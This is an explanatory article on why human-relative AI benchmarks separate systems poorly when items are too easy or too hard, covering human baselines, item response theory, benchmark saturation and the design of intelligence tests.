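# Human-relative benchmarks for AI capability: why tasks that everyone or no one can do are poor measures of intelligence

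## Benchmarks, scores and human baselines

Human-relative benchmarks test artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks that people also do, such as exam questions, puzzles or programming jobs, and compare the systems' scores with people's. Nearly every report that an AI system has reached "human level" or overtaken experts relies on such a test. These tests separate systems well in a middle range of difficulty and poorly outside it. If every test-taker passes a task, or every one fails it, the results do not show who is better. "Human level" is also only a single point, with no unit for measuring how far above or below it a system is. Psychologists had the same problems with exams for people about a century ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

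### From answers to a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Each task or question is called an item. GPQA, for example, has 448 items in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. One item gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and four candidate energy differences, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, and the test-taker must pick the one that would let a physicist tell the states apart. Under the scoring procedure described in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the model reasons step by step and ends with the letter of its choice in a set phrase. A program finds that phrase and compares the letter with the answer key, and the reasoning does not count toward the score.

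Benchmark results can be recorded in a table with a row for each system and a column for each item, where one marks a right answer and zero a wrong one. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call this table the response matrix. A system's accuracy is the share of ones in its row, so a system with 269 right answers out of 448 scores 60%. Accuracy doesn't show which items a system got right, so two systems can both score 60% with only a third of their right answers in common.

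Percentage scores also distinguish poorly between test-takers when a task is too easy or too hard for them. A task that everyone can do causes a ceiling effect, in which scores bunch at the top, and a task that no one can do causes a floor effect, in which scores bunch at the bottom. Both terms refer to where the scores lie, not to the difficulty of the task. Language models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test covering many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) gave that crowding at the top as their reason for writing a harder exam, which they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

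How well a test separates test-takers depends on who takes it as well as on its content. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and in *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) treat scores below 5% as noise. Paid volunteers from the general public solved 66% of the puzzle parts they attempted. The puzzles produced a useful spread of scores among people but a floor effect among models. On a four-option test the floor is 25%, the score expected from blind guessing, so the 30.6% that Vals AI recorded for the old model GPT-3.5 on the hardest GPQA questions is only slightly above it.

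### What 60% against 40% means

Suppose one system scores 60% and another 40%. Whether we can call the first 50% more capable depends on the type of scale, in a classification that the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published in 1946. The usual example is temperature.

An ordinal scale only gives an order, such as cold, warm and hot. An interval scale also has equal steps. Celsius is an interval scale, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the first number is no longer double the second. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Kelvin is a ratio scale, and in kelvins the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.035.

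A percentage score is a ratio scale for counting right answers, but not for measuring ability. Suppose two systems score 60 and 40 on a test of 100 items. If we add 100 items so easy that both systems pass them all, the scores become 80% and 70%, and the first system appears 14% more capable instead of 50%, although neither system has changed. Correcting for guessing widens the gap instead. If a test-taker on a four-option test either knows the answer or guesses blindly, a score of 60% corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers and a score of 40% to knowing 20%. That makes the ratio 2.3 instead of 1.5, and the scores alone can't determine which ratio is right.

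Equal gains in score also need not reflect equal gains in ability. A rise from 40% to 60% may come from learning routine material and a rise from 75% to 95% from solving the hardest items, or the reverse. Even the ranking of two systems can depend on the mix of questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with an early version, o1-preview, using a majority vote over 64 answers to each GPQA question. O1-preview scored higher in biology (73.7% to 68.4%), while o1 scored higher in chemistry (65.6% to 60.2%) and physics (94.2% to 89.5%). A test with enough biology questions would therefore rank o1-preview above o1.

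Truong and Koyejo compare a benchmark score to the height of mercury in a thermometer. People trust the height as a measure of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. For most benchmarks, nobody has worked out how scores relate to ability, so a two-point lead on MMLU doesn't establish that one model has more of any particular ability.

### Line, key and unit

People come into AI testing in three capacities, and criticism of one often gets mistaken for criticism of all.

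The most visible point of comparison for a model's score is the human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Most problems with claims of "human level" performance arise when a report leaves out the group or the conditions.

People also supply the tasks and the answer keys. RACE, a reading test for language models, takes its questions from the English exams of Chinese middle and high schools. Human mistakes can therefore distort scores, because an error in a key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the research group Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and found errors in 42% of the original problems.

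Finally, testers can measure a task's difficulty by human performance. They may rate a programming job by the hours a skilled engineer needs for it, or a question by how few people in the world could answer it. This works whether or not any particular group beats the machine.

A benchmark can use problems posed by humans and still lack a human baseline. Epoch AI runs a collection of open mathematical problems, which it describes in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). A program can check a proposed solution, but the mathematicians who posed the problems failed to solve them, so there is no human score to compare with.

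Sometimes the same group of people supplies both the human score and the answer key. In the first version of SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, at least three crowd workers answered each question. One worker's answer was the "human" performance, and the other workers' answers were the key. A worker could lose points merely by choosing a slightly different stretch of text from the others, so the score largely measured agreement among workers. In their paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) think this method probably understated how well people read.

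### Which people

IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, the best player available, whereas language benchmarks have mostly compared models with people who were easy to recruit. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that "human level" confuses the difficulty of the problems with the choice of people. They cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that human baselines often used small or convenience samples, tested people and models on different items, and did not report uncertainty.

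SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks that was a leading benchmark around 2020, illustrates all of these. Declerck and colleagues examined its human baselines for each task. Systems answered the whole test set, whereas people on most tasks answered a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, people answered 100 items, about 3% of the set, and scored 89.0%. One of the leading systems scored 92.4% on the full set. The claim that machines had passed people on BoolQ was based on this 3.4-point gap, but the choice of items alone gives the human score a margin of error of about six points either way.

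The method of combining people's answers matters just as much. On one SuperGLUE task, about the meanings of words in context, the testers averaged individual annotators' scores and got 80%. On most of the others they took a majority vote, often among five workers. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Real people share misunderstandings, so the gain would be smaller, but the same group can still produce a "human level" of 80% or one in the nineties.

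Pooling people's results raises the human baseline further. Many benchmarks report the share of tasks that at least one or two members of a panel solved, which is much higher than the average person's score. The original ARC puzzles, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, are the best-studied case. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave them to 1,729 online workers, with about ten people trying each puzzle in the harder of two public sets. *ARCANA* (2026) introduced a similar test of analogical reasoning, with about six people trying each task. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports results for eight teams of four or five, about forty strong mathematics students and specialists in all.

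| Benchmark | Average result | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder public set, three attempts | 64.2% | 98.8% (at least one person) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% of attempted parts | 100% (at least two people) |
| ARCANA | 69% | 96% (at least two people) |
| FrontierMath contest | 19% | 35% (at least one team) |

The pooled figure is useful for checking whether people can do the task at all, since a puzzle that two strangers solve is probably neither broken nor ambiguous. But it is a poor measure of how well an individual does. If ten people each have a 30% chance of solving any given puzzle, at least one of them will solve it 97% of the time. A panel of people who mostly fail can therefore look nearly perfect, and adding more people raises its score. On one ARCANA task, only one of the six people knew Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and that person solved the task.

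In late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 76% on a hidden set of ARC puzzles, and 88% with much more computing power. Whether that was above human level depends on which of two honest comparisons is used. o3 scored well above the average worker in LeGris and colleagues' study, whose test was if anything easier, since the public puzzles are generally easier than the private ones. But the two people who had first tried a private set of the puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

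Epoch AI's results had the same ambiguity. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the contest problems, slightly more than the average team but much less than the eight teams combined. The average understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all the advanced subjects. The combined score favors the humans, because it gives them eight tries at each problem and o4-mini only one. The contest also had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark. Adjusting for this raises the human range to between 30% and 52%, but the same adjustment predicts that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, where it actually scored 19%. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment because of this mismatch, and its doubt seems justified.

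*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in choosing AI experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields and set the baseline at the best human attempt on each task. Such a baseline is harder to beat when more people try the task, and the guaranteed minimum was two per task. On average, the better of two specialists picked at random ranks at the 67th percentile of specialists, the best of 24 at the 96th, and the best of a thousand at the 99.9th. The baseline is therefore some way below the level of the best human, and the gap depends on the budget for recruiting.

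*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, or the equivalent, and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) The researchers prefer this to the sample's maximum score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Reporting a percentile at least requires stating the population, and it uses the whole spread of results. It suits tests of everyday thinking better than tests of research mathematics, where nearly all of such a sample would presumably score zero and the 60th percentile would mean the same as the 90th.

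### Time, tools and pay

The same group of people can get different scores depending on how a test is run and marked. LeGris and colleagues' workers solved 47.8% of the harder ARC puzzles at the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. A quarter of them left before finishing, so the three-attempt figure could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on what one assumes about the puzzles they never tried. The 69% average in ARCANA counts answers that are right except for a typing error, and it falls to 58% if those are marked wrong.

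The effect of pay is harder to measure, because nobody seems to have varied pay in these tests while holding everything else constant. Workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task and $23.75 on six others. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the machines' lead on the $3.60 task, which is plausible but unproven. The ARC-AGI-2 volunteers received at least $115 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. They could also leave a puzzle within five seconds without it counting as an attempt, so the 66% figure may exclude some puzzles that people gave up on immediately.

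Time limits affect people and machines differently. The FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each problem. Epoch AI expected the human scores to rise substantially with more time. *TasteVal* did more than most to equalise conditions. Its experts had the same computing budget, deadline and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, and the organisers paid them for 4 to 16 hours of reading in the field beforehand.

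There is no natural set of conditions for a human baseline, since a chemist without a library is no better a "human" than a chemist with one, but testers can write down the conditions they used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what a reader needs: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and every difference between the human test and the machine's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. Most of the disputes above would be shorter if benchmark reports had always included this information.

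### The case of GPQA

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") has unusually careful human baselines, but even these are uncertain. Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2024, had specialists write questions that a clever outsider could not answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, in the original results, people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after excluding mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. After the same adjustment for blind guessing as before, scores of 65% and 34% correspond to knowing about 53% and 12% of the answers.

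The specialists' 65% is the combined score of people who were each tested only in their own subject. A biologist who took the physics questions would have counted as a non-specialist. A model that scores 65% across all three subjects has, in that sense, already shown more than any one of the specialists did.

Most testers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialist validators answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. This selection improves the questions but inflates the validators' scores on the subset, because their own answers decided which questions stayed in. The 65% from the full set no longer applies either, yet Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* still lists the 65% and the 34% beside scores on the subset. A proper human baseline for Diamond requires new specialists. OpenAI recruited some with doctorates in 2024, and Romero and colleagues put the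 specialists' average on Diamond at about 70%.

GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. GPT-4o reached 50.6% in OpenAI's tests, and in September 2024 o1 reached 77.3%, becoming the first model to beat the recruited specialists. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Vals AI later measured o1 at 73.2%, which is above the recruited specialists' score of about 70% but below the 74% that specialists achieved on the full set after discounting the mistakes they recognised. For about one generation of models, whether AI had reached expert level in science therefore depended on which published scores one used.

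The choice of table no longer matters, because Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, far above every recorded human score. Epoch AI observed in May 2026 that the old way of designing such tests assumed that human experts would outperform the machine. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. On its final list, dated 1 September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 95.45% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol follows with 95.20%, a difference of about half a question out of 198.

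## Why an item that all pass or all fail does not tell test-takers apart

Ten systems form 45 pairs. An item separates a pair when one system passes it and the other fails. If five of the ten pass, the item separates 25 pairs, because each of the five that passed can be paired with each of the five that failed. If nine pass, it separates only nine pairs, all involving the one system that failed. If all ten pass or all ten fail, it separates none. Removing it would then change every system's number of right answers by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

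In 1949 the psychologist George Ferguson turned this kind of count into an index for whole tests. Hankins (2007) revived it for medical research in *Questionnaire discrimination*. The index is the number of pairs of people with different scores, divided by the greatest number of such pairs the test could produce. It is 0 when everyone has the same score and 1 when all possible scores are equally common. For ten systems and a single item, it is 1 for a five-five split, 0.36 for a nine-one split and 0 for a unanimous result.

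Hankins calculated the index from 14,761 people's answers to a 12-question mental health survey with four possible responses to each question. When each response was scored from 0 to 3, the index was 0.96. When each was scored only 0 or 1, more than half of the people had a total score of zero and the index fell to 0.73. Reliability, the usual check on a questionnaire, did not reveal the problem because it was nearly the same under both scoring methods, at 0.88 and 0.89.

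Some differences between test-takers are due to luck, and a count of differences includes them. *Understanding Ferguson's δ*, a critical reply, gives the example of ten people who get ten different scores, which earns the test a perfect 1 on the index, but the example assumes that the scores contain no error. If ten systems answered an item by tossing coins, the item would separate 22.5 pairs on average, close to the maximum, and we would learn nothing about the systems. An item must split test-takers to tell them apart, but we also need to know how the chance of success depends on ability.

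### The item curve

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate ability and item difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In a widely used version, the chance P that a test-taker passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and exp is the exponential function. The zero of the scale is a convention, and testers usually put it at the average ability of some population (Livingston, 2020, *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*).

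On an item with a = 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. This rises to 88% for someone two units more able, 98.2% at four units and 99.75% at six. The same figures give the chance of failing for test-takers below the item's difficulty, so someone four units below it has a 1.8% chance of passing. The curve is steep near the item's difficulty and nearly flat far from it in either direction.

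Researchers now fit the same curve to AI results, with language models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the items. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that this assumes a single order of ability, in which a better model has a better chance on every item. AI systems don't always meet this assumption, but the curve is still the simplest way to see what happens to very easy and very hard items.

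### How much one answer is worth

Item information measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of a test-taker's ability. In lecture notes, Newsom (2025) gives the general formula as the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. The slope matters because an answer reveals something about ability only if the chance of success changes with ability. The variance reflects how much the answer varies by luck.

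For the logistic curve, the slope is easy to find. Differentiating 1/(1 + exp(−x)) gives exp(−x)/(1 + exp(−x))², which is just P multiplied by 1 − P. Since x is a(θ − b), the chain rule adds a factor of a, and the slope is aP(1 − P). Squaring this and dividing by P(1 − P) leaves

information = a²P(1 − P)

The number of pairs of systems an item separates depends on the same product as the information formula. If a share p of n systems passes an item, the item separates n²p(1 − p) pairs. For ten systems, that is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 pairs if five pass and 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 pairs if nine pass. Here p is the share of a group that passes, whereas P in the information formula is one test-taker's chance of success. Both products are largest when p or P is one half, and zero when it is 0 or 1.

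The table shows how fast information falls when a = 1. The gap is the distance between ability and difficulty, in either direction.

| Gap | Chance of passing if the item is too easy | Chance of passing if it is too hard | Information | Items needed to equal one well-matched item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.018 | about 14 |
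| 6 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0025 | about 100 |

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred well-matched items therefore give a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items at a gap of 4 give 0.75, and a hundred at a gap of 6 give 2.0. Reaching 0.2 at a gap of 6 would take about 10,000 items.

Real tests mix items of different difficulty, which widens the range of ability they measure well, but that range is still limited. The textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* works through a test of five items with difficulties between −1 and 1. For a test-taker with an ability of 0, the total information is 2.38 and the standard error is 0.65. At an ability of 3 or −3, the information is only 0.16, which makes the standard error about 2.5.

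More discriminating items don't solve the problem either. When difficulty exactly matches the test-taker's ability, an item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1. But when difficulty and ability differ by 2, it gives less (0.07 against 0.105), and when they differ by 4, it gives less than a tenth as much, because a steeper curve flattens out sooner.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks*, found what looks like this effect when they fitted a more elaborate version of the curve to 12 language models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranked second of the 11 for average discrimination but last for average information. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ranked last for discrimination but first for information. This is probably because GSM8K's items, though more discriminating, were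 too easy for most of the models, while GPQA Diamond's were closer to their level. The leading models have since passed 95% on GPQA Diamond, so its items presumably provide much less information about those models.

Guessing makes items that are too hard even less useful. In the textbook's example, an item with a = 1.5 provides 0.11 units of information about a test-taker two units below its difficulty. If test-takers who don't know the answer have a 20% chance of guessing it, this falls to 0.016. On a four-option test with a = 1, it takes about 11 items that are four units too easy, or about 166 that are four units too hard, to provide as much information as one well-matched item.

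Careless slips and errors in the answer key similarly reduce the information that easy items provide. Zhou and colleagues' formula accounts for these by capping the chance of success on each item, even for the best system. With a cap of 95%, an item four units too easy provides only about a quarter of the information it would provide without the cap.

### Perfect scores and zeros

A test-taker who gets everything right has no finite ability estimate under the usual method, maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. Suppose a system passes all 100 items of a test, each with a = 1 and a difficulty of 0. The chance of doing so is 16% at an ability of 4, 78% at 6, 97% at 8 and 99.5% at 10. The chance keeps rising with ability, so the best estimate is infinity. For a score of zero, the best estimate is minus infinity. *The Basics of Item Response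 Theory* explains that computer programs handle these cases by dropping the test-taker from the analysis and printing a row of asterisks.

A single mistake makes the estimate finite but still imprecise. On the same test, 99 right answers give an estimate of 4.6 with a standard error of about 1, and 98 give 3.9. One more right answer raises the estimate by 0.7 near the top of the scale, but by only 0.04 in the middle, between 50 and 51 right answers.

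The same thing happens to items. If every system passes an item, the best estimate of its difficulty is minus infinity, and the data can't show whether it was trivial or only a little too easy for that group. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which fits these curves to tests of logical reasoning, first removes items that all models got right or all got wrong.

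A score of 0 out of 100 still puts an upper limit on a system's likely ability. A system with a 3% chance on each item would fail all 100 about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 is 0.048. If the items are similar and the attempts independent, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system's success rate on such items is below about 3%. With a = 1, this puts its ability at least 3.5 units below the items' difficulty. By the same reasoning, a system that passes all 100 is at least 3.5 units above it.

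Neither result limits how much further the system's ability might be from the items' difficulty. Adding more items of the same difficulty helps very little. With 1,000 failures instead of 100, the highest plausible success rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, but the bound on ability moves by only 2.3 units. Livingston's practical advice for a perfect score is to give a harder test.

### The same item with other test-takers

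A single item can separate the members of one group but not another, just as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles separate people but not models. Finding a toy under a cloth does not separate healthy adults, but it separates infants of different ages and could separate animals or robots. On the scale above, the adults might be eight units past the item's difficulty, while the infants are within one or two units of it. Calling an item "uninformative" therefore means that it is uninformative about the particular test-takers being compared.

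On some benchmarks, AI systems have gone from failing almost every problem to solving almost every one within a few years. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. When the problems came out in 2021, the best model in the accompanying paper, GPT-2, solved 6.9%. In the leaderboard data collected for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and the fifth-placed model had 98.2%, a difference of five problems. The problems separated models well only between 2021, when they were too hard for nearly every model, and 2025, when they were too easy for the leading ones.

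The most informative items can change even for a single system. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) simulated testing a model repeatedly during its training. Halfway through training, the most informative items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, were those whose difficulty was close to the model's ability then. As the model improves with further training, other items become the most informative.

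Benchmark designers rarely choose items with one model in mind, so many items provide little information about any given model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how much information items in safety benchmarks provide about a model of median ability. On AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, a small number of sharply discriminating items provided most of the information. On another benchmark, SimpleSafety, the information was spread more evenly.

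*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which extends Zhou and colleagues' method, found that a large share of benchmark items gave almost no information (less than 0.0001). This share was highest for the weakest and strongest models, which are the ones people most want to compare. Part of this loss of information comes from treating each item's estimated difficulty as exactly right. Averaging over the plausible difficulties avoids most of it, so some of those items may be more useful than they look. But the problem remains at the extremes, because averaging can't make an item informative if it's far too easy under every plausible estimate.

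### Meeting a standard

The reasoning so far applies to tests meant to tell test-takers apart, but tests often have another purpose. A norm-referenced test, such as an intelligence test, scores people by comparison with a population, and its designers tend to discard items that everyone passes. A criterion-referenced test checks whether someone meets a stated requirement. If every candidate in a driving test stops at the red light, the examiner can't use that to rank them but has still learned that each one meets an important requirement. A failure would matter even more because hardly anyone fails.

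Close, Kellaghan and colleagues used a typical criterion-referenced rule in a study of schoolchildren. If a test had two or three items on an objective, a pupil needed two correct answers to count as having mastered it. If it had eight, the pupil needed six. They allowed for mistakes because a pupil who has learned the material can still slip. Under the six-out-of-eight rule, a pupil with a 90% chance of getting each item right passes 96% of the time, while one with a 50% chance passes 14% of the time. The result shows whether the pupil has probably mastered the objective, regardless of how many classmates passed.

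Even a criterion-referenced test needs items that some people would fail. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, disputed the view that such tests can do without variation in their results, arguing that it mistakenly judges items by a single sample. An item that a whole class passes after a course may have split the same class before it. If everyone who lacks the skill would also pass the item, passing it is no evidence of the skill. Livingston notes that a test with a pass mark should have most of its information near that mark, so a test for a minimum standard needs items that are hard for people just below the standard, even if everyone who takes it is far above.

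Failing a very easy item is strong evidence of lower ability. Suppose a system is either four units above an item's difficulty or exactly level with it. It would pass 98.2% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. A pass therefore shifts the odds towards the stronger possibility by a factor of about 2, while a failure shifts them towards the weaker one by a factor of about 28. The item still gives little information about a system four units above it, because information is an average over both outcomes and such a system fails less than 2% of the time.

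The factor of 28 also holds only if low ability is the sole cause of failure. If a slip or a bad answer key spoils 5% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, the factor drops to about 8. And if the system has also passed much harder items, the evidence conflicts. Livingston warns that when someone misses easy items and passes difficult ones, the maximum likelihood estimate may be far from their actual ability. Finding out why the system failed the easy item may then be more useful than adjusting one overall score.

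The objection is right that extreme items can certify a minimum or reveal a limit, but they don't show how far a system is from that bound. An introduction to item response theory from the Council of Europe pictures three items as three cuts in a line, ignoring luck. The cuts divide the line into four pieces, and a person's answers show which piece they are in. The two middle pieces have two ends, but the outer two, for people who pass everything or fail everything, have only one. Two systems that both pass all three items could therefore be equal, or one could be far ahead.

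If a system passes an item of difficulty 0 and fails one of difficulty 10, its ability probably lies between them, but that range is very wide. Narrowing it requires items of intermediate difficulty, which some systems in that range pass and others fail.

### Saturated benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. The definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another.

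One study measured how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that AI developers had repeatedly used in their reports between 2022 and 2025. For each benchmark, it divided the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio, R. The study's saturation index, exp(−R²), is 1 if the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, the gap was 1 percentage point and the standard error 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, written after many models were scoring near the top of MMLU, the gap was 11.4 points and the index 0.22.

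Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation, and 14 of these had at least 0.9. The finding that nearly half are saturated is imprecise, because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling and so can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tasks, had an index of 0.99 although the top models scored only about 79%, and the researchers describe it as stagnant.

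The figure also depends heavily on how the study estimated the standard error. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, it used the square root of the number of items, so MATH-500 counted as having about 22. With all 500 items, its standard error would be 0.7 points and its index 0.14, which the study classes as low saturation. When the study used full item counts for every benchmark, the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore much better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

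The age of a benchmark and its number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the properties together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The number of citations had no clear effect after accounting for age.

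Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More items mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. If MATH-500 had 8,000 items and the same five scores, its index would be 0.71 instead of 0.92. This drop reflects a real advantage, since a larger test can detect smaller differences. But a lower index doesn't show that models take longer to master larger benchmarks, and adding thousands of items that all the leading models pass would not help to rank them.

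Some popular remedies for saturation made little difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or other closed formats. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks, however, held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, perhaps because experts can write harder questions.

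Private test sets, whose questions the public can't see, were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't protect a benchmark. Only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, we would expect this result from the item curve, because models' abilities can rise past the difficulty of the questions even when secrecy keeps the answers out of their training data.

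## What human intelligence tests leave out

Intelligence tests are the oldest attempt to measure general ability with a set of questions, and AI researchers have borrowed their format and statistics. Test designers look for questions that some people answer correctly and others don't. This makes the tests useful for comparing people, but it also excludes most of the abilities that people have in common.

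### Choosing the questions

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first intelligence test in 1905 to help Paris schools decide which children needed special classes. They had no theory of intelligence to start from. As Akbay recounts in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, a critical history of the field, they tried questions on children, compared the results with outside evidence such as teachers' assessments, and revised the test where the two disagreed.

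Lewis Terman adapted the test for the United States in 1916. He and a colleague tried it on almost 2,300 children and based the statistics on the results of 905. Terman removed questions that were too hard or too easy, so that the average child of each age would score 100. For the 1937 revision, he and Maud Merrill arranged the items so that half of each mental-age group passed. An item separates the most pairs of test-takers when half of them pass it.

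Designers can also remove a difference they don't want to measure. On Terman's first version, girls under 14 did slightly better than boys, and older boys did slightly better than girls. In 1937 Terman and Merrill dropped items that seemed less fair to one sex, which reduced the difference without any change in the children.

### A bell curve with a mean of 100

Terman's IQ, or intelligence quotient, was a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who did as well as the average ten-year-old scored 125. But the spread of IQ scores, usually measured by the standard deviation, changed with age. A child two standard deviations below average scored 76 at age 6 and 84 at age 14, so the same standing among children of the same age produced different IQs.

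David Wechsler, a hospital psychologist in New York, solved this by dropping the quotient. His scores give a person's distance from the average of their age group in standard deviations. Modern tests usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means a score two standard deviations above average, not 30% more of anything. About 2.3% of people score higher than that if scores follow a bell curve.

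The bell curve of test scores comes partly from the choice of items. Suppose three children can solve problems up to levels 1, 2 and 3. With one problem from each level, they score 1, 2 and 3. If we add seven more level-3 problems, they score 1, 2 and 10, and the strongest child seems far ahead. Terman and Merrill knew about this difficulty. They had to assume that intelligence follows a bell curve to get equal units, and they could not check that assumption without already having such units. IQ is therefore an ordinal scale, and an interval scale only if their assumption is right.

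### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in the early twentieth century and proposed that a single general factor, g, explains this pattern. Psychologists estimate g by factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could produce the correlations among many tests. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Richard Haier, editor-in-chief of the journal *Intelligence*, who calls the pattern the most replicated finding in psychology. Its meaning is still disputed.

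Correlations depend only on differences between people. If everyone learned another thousand words, the correlations between vocabulary and other tests would not change. If everyone had the same vocabulary, a vocabulary test would contribute nothing to g, because there would be no differences to correlate.

Smaller reductions in spread have the same effect to a lesser degree, which statisticians call restriction of range. If two tests correlate at 0.6 in the whole population, the correlation falls to about 0.35 in a group selected to have half the usual spread on one test, and to about 0.07 in a group with a tenth of the usual spread. The relationship between the two abilities is the same in all three cases.

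Walking across a room is an extreme example. Nearly all healthy adults can do it, so among them it hardly correlates with anything. In a mixed group of adults and infants, it would correlate strongly with vocabulary. An ability can therefore be almost uncorrelated with g among adults and still be complex and important.

### What everyone can do, and what no one can

Typical adult tests have no items on recognising a friend, walking through a cluttered kitchen or following a simple conversation. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, note that regular IQ tests leave out important elements of intelligence that almost all humans share. Some of these elements appear in tests for young children, people with intellectual disabilities and animals, because those groups differ in them.

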